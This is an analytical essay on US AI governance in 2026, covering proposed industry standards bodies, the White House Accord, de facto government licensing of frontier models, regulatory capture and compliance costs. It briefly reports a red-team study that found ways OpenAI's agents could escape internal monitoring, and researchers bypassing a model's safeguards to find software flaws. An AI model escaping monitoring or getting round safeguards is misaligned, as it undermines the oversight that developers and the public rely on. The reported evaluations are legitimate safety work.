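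The administration considered a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for the SEC to supervise it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. FERC already supervises a self-regulatory body for the power grid, though Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee such bodies. The SEC's authority concerns securities, so requiring AI developers to join would probably have needed a new law. The SEC would have brought experience in overseeing self-regulatory bodies but little knowledge of AI.

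### How the federal plan stalled

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 connects the failure to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These explanations are compatible, since the two executives may have changed officials' minds, or officials may have already agreed with them. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, so they do not corroborate each other.

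Zuckerberg and Huang had different businesses to protect. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's position that no public or private body should govern AI and that each company should take responsibility for its own products. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a coordinated slowdown would probably hurt its sales. Both men may also have sincerely thought the plan unwise. Huang said in September that predictions of human extinction had no scientific basis.

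The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. This in effect gave every large company a veto. If six companies each had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a plan and decided independently, all six would accept it only about a quarter of the time. Any plan they all accepted would also probably be close to what the most reluctant company wanted.

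### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a standards body anyway. Hassabis had by then stepped down from running Google's AI work and become chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 12 September he linked to what he called "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI". OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working together, and on 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* disclosed the plan for SAFA.

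The three companies had wanted federal oversight and lost it, so SAFA's lack of a supervisor reflects the government's choice at least as much as theirs. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also work out what the companies' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice, which could matter a great deal. For example, if a developer has promised to pause when a model reaches a "high" level of risk, whoever defines "high" decides whether the promise ever applies.

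The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some members thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources for the job, which seems right given its $10 million budget. But the three developers could easily afford a better laboratory than the government's, and officials might then come to rely on a tester that answers to the companies. SAFA's enforcement powers were also unsettled.

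The candidates for its leading jobs had strong political connections. For chief executive, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the lists.

Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without ties. Paul Christiano is a respected safety researcher who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. That seat would probably disqualify him as an independent governor, but advisers don't have to meet that test. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. As an adviser, she might help set the qualifications that METR would have to meet. Both would bring expertise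 that SAFA badly needs, and excluding everyone in their position would leave few candidates.

Smaller developers had complained before the details came out. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The plans gave him some grounds, since the founders had not decided which companies could join or vote. The founders would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and could set the threshold just above or just below a rival's model. 李 relays a different criticism, made to The Information by a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding another organisation.

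SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch, but more reliable sources have not confirmed it. The founders had aimed to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while Nvidia and xAI do not, so neither the Forum nor the group of signatories covers the whole industry.

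Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

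The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord leaves room for later laws but creates no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

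Zuckerberg proposed the Accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it, according to reports that Stan (2026) cites in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The government adopted it after its own plan for a regulator had stalled. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which closely fits Zuckerberg's earlier opposition to industry-wide coordination.

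This recalls Richard Olney's advice to the railroads that a nominal commission would protect them from harsher laws and satisfy the public. Yet the Accord goes further than some of its signatories' earlier promises, and companies that had fought over safety all summer agreed to let outsiders check their controls. The Accord could do some good even if Zuckerberg meant it to forestall regulation.

### Auditors hired before the standards exist

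The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the White House's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will "aim" to have convened its board committee, according to the White House statement reported by CNA. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

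The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. A company could choose one partly for the auditor's views on what those standards should be. It could also let the auditor help write them, which would bring in outside expertise but leave the auditor checking its own work.

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. The six signatories are the only customers for these audits. An auditor with two of them as clients would lose half its Accord income if it offended one.

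The standard auditors apply may be a bigger problem than the fee. Under the Accord, they assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer plans to review one in a thousand of its agents' actions. An auditor who finds that it does so can report success, even though the plan might miss nearly every serious incident. Unless the companies agree on demanding minimum standards, a clean audit will show little more than that a company follows its own rules.

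The published commitments do not give the task force power to reject an auditor or a standard. The board committees also give reviewers little independence from the company, because its shareholders elect its directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so an independent director can ask awkward questions but cannot easily stay on the board against his wishes.

### How independent an evaluator can be

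METR shows that an evaluator does not have to depend on developers' money. It has historically taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. It still depends on them for access and for permission to publish what it learns.

In autumn 2026 METR published two unfavourable findings about frontier developers that evaluators captured in the ordinary sense would have been very unlikely to release. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, described several ways in which OpenAI's agents could escape the company's monitoring. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found them during three weeks of deep access. In November METR stated publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

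The limits appeared in the same month. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is a plausible safety reason, but a company that wanted to protect a commercial lead would say the same. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

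Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

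The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss somebody who mishandles secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, so nobody independent ruled on whether the evaluator needed the information. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If their colleagues became more careful as a result, METR would learn less, whatever OpenAI's motive.

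OpenAI's embedded assessors, who began work the following month, faced similar restrictions on whom they could talk to. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Such access will be most useful if employees can also volunteer information without first asking their managers. Neither the Accord nor the reported plans for SAFA protect employees who do so.

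### A dispute over the yardstick

Two of SAFA's planned founders have begun to argue in public about what a limit on AI should measure. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

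To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage of N words and records the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to each word before seeing it. Perplexity is then

P = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and over the years models that predict text better have generally been more capable.

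Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at tasks without making it any better at predicting text.

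Suppose the limit were a perplexity of 8. A model that scored 7.9 would need clearance, but a rival's model that scored 8.1 would not, even if heavy reinforcement learning had made it better at hacking. A developer approaching the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and spend the money on more reinforcement learning. The limit would then favour whichever company was best at reinforcement learning, and might not slow anyone down.

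Thomas would use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which developers his proposed body covers. But Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer could therefore reach the frontier without being covered, unless the law also used revenue or tested capabilities directly.

Both companies have a commercial stake in the answer, and outsiders cannot easily check either company's claims. Anyone can measure the perplexity of an open-weight model, but developers of closed models rarely release the probabilities needed to calculate it. Still, it is mildly encouraging that a rival with the necessary expertise publicly identified weaknesses in OpenAI's proposal within four days. The same discussion inside a SAFA working group might have produced a private compromise that suited both companies,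 and it would have been much harder for the public to learn that the chosen measure had known flaws.

### Exposure to capture, and evidence of it

The five powers of a rule-making body give a rough measure of how exposed these arrangements are.

| Power | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA as planned | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership boundary | Capability, safety record and willingness to contribute | Undecided | Companies that choose to sign |
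| Board | Six employees of member firms | Undecided, with prominent outsiders considered for chair | A committee of each company's own directors |
| Writing rules | Voluntary guidance by the forum | Standards written by the new body | The signatories, together and separately |
| Testing and enforcement | None | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA too; no settled penalties | Auditors chosen by each company; no penalties |
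| Funding | Members' fees | Probably the developers | Each company pays its own auditor |

In every column, the companies hold most of the assigned powers, and no public agency can overturn a decision. The nuclear operators' institute was formally just as exposed to capture, but it worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. SAFA and the Accord's signatories face only the possibility that a government will act later. That possibility was not negligible in 2026, because the US government had already frozen one company's models.

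Proving capture requires more than showing that a body is vulnerable to it. The forum has no legal duty to the public that its members could have diverted it from, and SAFA has issued no rules. OpenAI's dismissals would be relevant if the company had meant to keep damaging facts from an evaluator, but the two sides dispute its intent.

The stalled federal plan comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. Someone alleging capture could define the public interest as safety tests by people the developer does not choose, which most Americans told Gallup they wanted. Policy then moved away from that standard. A supervised body was under serious consideration in July, but in September the plan was for developers to choose their own auditors. Two chief executives had publicly opposed the supervised body, and one of them reportedly wrote its replacement.

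But the White House had its own reasons for preferring light regulation. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and officials might have dropped the order even if Zuckerberg and Huang had never spoken. Zuckerberg had also argued openly for company-by-company responsibility, and he may believe that it serves the public best. The companies that the supervisor would have overseen had asked for one. They may have accepted real oversight, or they may have expected it to burden their rivals more. The case shows substantial industry influence on a policy, but not that the influence was decisive or that anyone meant to defeat the public interest. Capture also requires a lasting or repeated diversion from the public interest, and this episode took about eleven weeks.

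## Government approval of AI models: who is in the room

In the summer of 2026, US officials decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could sell their strongest models and to whom, although no law had created an AI licensing agency. The companies had no vote in these decisions, unlike in the bodies they run.

Companies can capture an agency even if it gives them no seats. Boeing had no seat at the FAA, but its employees did much of the FAA's checking. An AI licensing agency would have to find out what a model can do, and the developer controls the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies currently give testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The agency would also need staff who understand the models, many of whom would come from the developers. It would need tests and thresholds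 too, and a company that offers a workable draft early can set the agenda. An agency without a fixed procedure also has to settle disputes by negotiation, usually with only officials and the company present.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI called for licensing as early as May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences.

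By mid-July 2026 the heads of all three leading American developers had published proposals, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it was set up, while Hassabis preferred the industry-funded body described earlier. Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

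The companies had also published policy papers in June. According to Thomas, OpenAI's paper argued for building on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small testing centre in the Commerce Department. Google's paper proposed that each country eventually test its own developers and accept other countries' approvals. This would save much duplicated work, but people would depend on foreign supervisors that might ignore their losses.

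Axios notes that these three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, and that startups would find such a process much harder. The proposals may still be sincere, since Amodei's proposal would let the government stop his own company's products, and Anthropic repeated its support for such a power on the day the government shut down two of its models.

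### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and the White House began work on an executive order. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a new model. A&O Shearman, a law firm, describes the final 30-day limit as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions. President Trump called off a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed the order on 2 June.

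Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. The period ends at the first release to outside partners, which may come well before the public launch. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce.

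Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details with developers. Outside researchers might see some of the assessments, but the order gives them no part in the decisions. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it spent the ten weeks to 30 June working with the government as officials developed the approach behind the order.

### Nineteen days without Fable

That work did not protect Anthropic. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut them down for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the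 company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It also calls the order a poor fit for export controls, which normally target defined uses such as weapons development.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the finding was not unusual.

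The administration blamed Anthropic. One official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another cited the company's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's technical case seems better supported, although the company ran the tests itself. Who refused to cooperate is much harder to judge from outside.

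Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to his letter to the company, which Reuters saw and DW summarises, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

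Anthropic also publicly offered the government its own technical staff to work alongside official evaluators, a large amount of computing power, and evaluations and tools that officials could use across the industry. CAISI has little money, so it has strong reason to accept. The help could make its tests much better, but one developer would be helping to build the tests that its rivals have to pass.

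Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, is a good example of agenda-setting. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and it noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
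- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

On the first criterion, a jailbreak gets a low score if other available models can already do the same thing. That was Anthropic's main defence in June. The principle makes sense for a single case, since blocking one model achieves little when many others can do the same. But it also means that a dangerous ability counts for less once several developers have released models with it. If officials adopted the scale, their threshold for acting would keep rising as the industry progressed.

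### GPT-5.6 and the cost of saying no

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved, but did not order it to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to The Decoder, Altman told employees that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

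OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

A company may find it cheaper to accept a voluntary request than to refuse. Let D be the cost of the delay, L the loss from a forced shutdown and q the chance that refusing leads to one. The company does better to comply when

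D < qL.

In a hypothetical case where a two-week delay would cost a company $50 million and a shutdown would cost $500 million, the company should comply if it puts the chance of a shutdown above 10 per cent. Anthropic's shutdown two weeks earlier must have raised any developer's estimate of that chance. But fear of a shutdown does not fully explain OpenAI's compliance, because OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before then.

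### Licensing in all but name

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He asks which models it covers, who has seen its rules and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his longer version of the case, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though Congress never explicitly gave him those powers.

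Conner worries most about abuse, such as officials secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. He doesn't say that either has happened, and he accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks to Semafor.

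The description fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. After 12 June, Anthropic could not legally offer its models to foreign nationals without the government's permission, whereas OpenAI could in theory have said no. An ordinary licence also has published conditions that an applicant can try to meet.

The administration finished the framework around 1 August but would not publish it. Officials briefed a handful of invited companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the result of a review, or even that one took place. In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell what he meant by that.

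Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued four federal bodies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

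*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, goes through the government's index of the records. The framework is seven pages long. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, officials told developers which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. They sent these over 12 weeks, or about one every three days. The government says it must withhold the partners' names partly because they come from the companies' confidential customer lists.

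A White House spokesperson told reporters that officials need not broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train for it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long stated openly which encryption and computing hardware they cover, while officials kept their methods classified. De Mooy proposes publishing similar thresholds for AI, along with reasons, a route of appeal and time limits. Publishing time limits, at least, seems unlikely to help attackers.

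### Capture, pressure or a closed bargain

The June restrictions look mostly like pressure by the state. Both companies objected, and one lost its best products for nearly three weeks. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the industry itself to divert policy, so a restriction the affected companies fought does not qualify. The pressure was not necessarily improper, since officials may simply have feared what a model with Mythos's abilities could do without its safeguards.

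The order itself offers some evidence of capture. Developers benefited when the review period fell from 90 days to 30, participation became voluntary, and they gained a role in choosing partners. But the shorter period reportedly resulted from a dispute among officials, and nobody has shown that the companies caused it. The developers' interests also differed. The finding that led to Anthropic's shutdown came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. No evidence suggests that Amazon wanted the shutdown, but an agency that acts quickly on one developer's findings about another gives developers a way to delay their rivals.

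The period since August is better described as a closed bargain. The government gets early access to the models and keeps its discretion, and the companies get their releases approved and their customer lists protected. Those left out include smaller developers, outside researchers and foreign users. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations have early access, with no published rules on who is eligible. An organisation such as a hospital can't ask for early access if it doesn't know that others have it. A bank that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own security flaws first.

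Anthropic says it would prefer strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, and OpenAI says it would prefer a repeatable process. They may mean it, though a company can safely call for a law it does not expect Congress to pass soon.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether this bargain has become capture. Carpenter and Moss would look for a shift away from a defined public interest, but outsiders don't know what standard the reviewers started with, so they wouldn't know if it fell.

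### The people who can judge the models

CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards in June and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict may well be right, but the public had only Anthropic's summary of it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in the month to stop publishing its assessments.

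Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the order to stop publishing. Some officials thought he was trying to take over work that CAISI already did. The White House had also made CAISI withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. It may have done so because CAISI is competent, or because CAISI is familiar and easy to deal with.

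In April a former Anthropic researcher took over as head of the centre, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

Any agency that licenses frontier models would have as much trouble as SAFA finding experts without ties to the companies. A former employee can tell which of a developer's excuses are credible, but may also own its shares or hope to return. If the agency rejects everyone with that background, it will probably have to borrow staff whom the developers still pay. Hiring a former employee seems safer, provided the person sells any shares and stays out of decisions about the old employer for a time.

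Recusal works less well when there are so few developers. If three companies each submit four models a year, an agency head who came from one of them would have to recuse themselves from a third of the agency's decisions. The rest would concern that company's two main competitors, so a strict decision could look like a favour to the head's former employer.

Political dismissals make the problem worse. Under a fixed conflict-of-interest rule, candidates know in advance what they must give up. But if officials can remove a director for having worked for an employer they dislike, good candidates will be reluctant to apply, and whoever gets the job will have reason to please the White House. Nguyen and colleagues propose increasing the number of experts outside the companies through stable careers in evaluation and scholarships in return for public service. This is the best long-term answer,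 but it won't supply many experienced examiners in 2027.

### Private verifiers and the lenient examiner

A government can ease its staffing problem by licensing private organisations to do the testing. California's Senate Bill 813 would create a state commission to set standards and license "independent verification organisations". A developer that passed one of their reviews could gain some protection in lawsuits. In April 2026, Thomas described the bill as pending. If it had not passed by the end of California's two-year legislative session on 31 August, it would have to start again.

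In August, the Center for American Progress called the AI Kill Switch Act and the newly introduced FRONTIER Act early attempts in Congress to deal with some of the problems Conner describes. Any federal scheme that relied on private verifiers would have to specify who licenses them, who chooses among them and who pays.

Under the California bill, the commission decides which organisations may act as verifiers. Thomas objects that developers would have no direct role in setting standards, which would leave the commission short of information. That is a real drawback, but the lack of a direct role also makes the commission harder for developers to capture. He also objects that participation is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could skip the review and accept the legal risk.

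The choice of verifier is the weak point. Developers seek the review for their own benefit, so they would most likely pay for it and choose the verifier, as they do with their auditors under the White House Accord. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose that a model deserves to fail, and that each verifier has a chance p of passing it by mistake. If the developer can try k verifiers in turn and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes it is

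1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each verifier wrongly approves one bad model in five, a developer that can try five verifiers will get a bad model approved 67 per cent of the time, even if none of them is dishonest or unusually careless. The real effect could be smaller, because verifiers that use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. It could also be larger, because developers will learn which verifier is the most lenient and go there first. Stricter verifiers would then lose business and have a reason to lower their standards.

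One related proposal is meant to reverse this incentive. If a verifying body lost its licence because of one member's safety failure, all its members would lose their legal protection, so each would want to join a strict body. Thomas doubts that this would work for bodies with few members, because there would be little peer pressure. There are so few frontier developers that five verifying bodies might have one or two members each. A commission would also hesitate to withdraw a licence if that exposed several of the largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

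It would be simpler to stop developers from choosing their verifier. If the commission assigned one at random and did not allow a second attempt elsewhere, the chance of passing the bad model would fall back to 20 per cent. Requiring developers to register every review before it starts and to publish failures would also help, because the records would show whether a model passed on its first attempt or after four failures.

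## Do safety rules shut out rivals? The evidence on compliance costs and antitrust exemptions

Mandatory tests, audits and licences cost money, and a cost that a large developer hardly notices could keep a small one out of the market. Critics suspect that the leading developers ask for rules in order to shut out smaller rivals. Their suspicion grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive also asked for permission to coordinate with competitors.

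### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a firm might welcome an expense. A dominant firm gains from a costly rule if the rule pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up that firm's own cost per unit. With ΔP for the rise in price and ΔAC for the rise in the firm's average cost at its existing level of sales, the firm gains when

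ΔP > ΔAC.

This can happen when the rule costs rivals more than it costs the dominant firm, so that they sell less or charge more. No rival has to go out of business, and the dominant firm does not have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson described an example: an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining that hurt small mines most because they used more labour per ton of coal.

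A safety test can have the same effect if its cost depends little on the size of the company. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion and 40 per cent for one with $50 million.

It is less clear whether the large developer comes out ahead. If the small one gives up, and the large one wins half of its sales and keeps 60 cents of each dollar as profit, the large developer gains $15 million, less than the $20 million it spent on the test. To break even, it would have to drive out rivals with about $67 million in combined revenue. But small rivals also hold prices down. If their departure let the large developer raise its prices by 0.1 per cent without losing customers, the extra revenue would cover the cost of the test. The large developer's motive to drive out small rivals therefore depends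 mostly on how much they hold prices down. Open-weight models probably do so a good deal, since they usually cost less than closed ones.

### Why an alliance reveals little about motives

The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which R Street applies to AI, comes from a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers never had to defend it in public.

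Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a similar alliance in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to keep plants from switching to western coal. A simple limit on emissions could have cleaned the air for less money, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

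It is hard to tell from a company's support for a safety rule whether it sincerely fears AI or wants to burden its rivals. Suppose a developer that sincerely fears AI would support a testing rule nine times in ten, and one that only wants to burden its rivals would support it eight times in ten. An observer who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees a developer support the rule, should raise the chance that it is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent. A company can also have both motives, and its executives may not know which one matters more to them.

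A company's specific requests are more informative, and Anthropic's are mixed. The rules in its June 2026 framework would bind only the largest developers, which does not fit a plan to crush startups. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes Amodei as writing that obeying AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would normally ask for that shield.

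But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft the company has shared with members of Congress that would limit the government's power to block models. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer's loss of control over the model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, having lost its best models for nearly three weeks that summer without a hearing. The limits may be reasonable, but they protect a developer from its regulator and do nothing to keep out rivals. If this part of the bill is an attempt at capture, it is closer to the corrosive kind.

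### Concentration after Europe's data protection law

No frontier AI rule has been in force long enough to show its effect on competition, so the best evidence comes from other technology rules. In May 2018 the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation, which limits what companies may do with personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied the effect by recording which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic.

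One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, with Google's and Facebook's vendors gaining relative share. Across all vendors, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, about seven months later, but they lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

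The rise in concentration may have faded because websites stopped worrying about enforcement and went back to using as many vendors as before. Concentration stayed higher in the one category where regulators kept up the pressure. A strictly enforced AI rule might therefore have a more lasting effect than the averages suggest.

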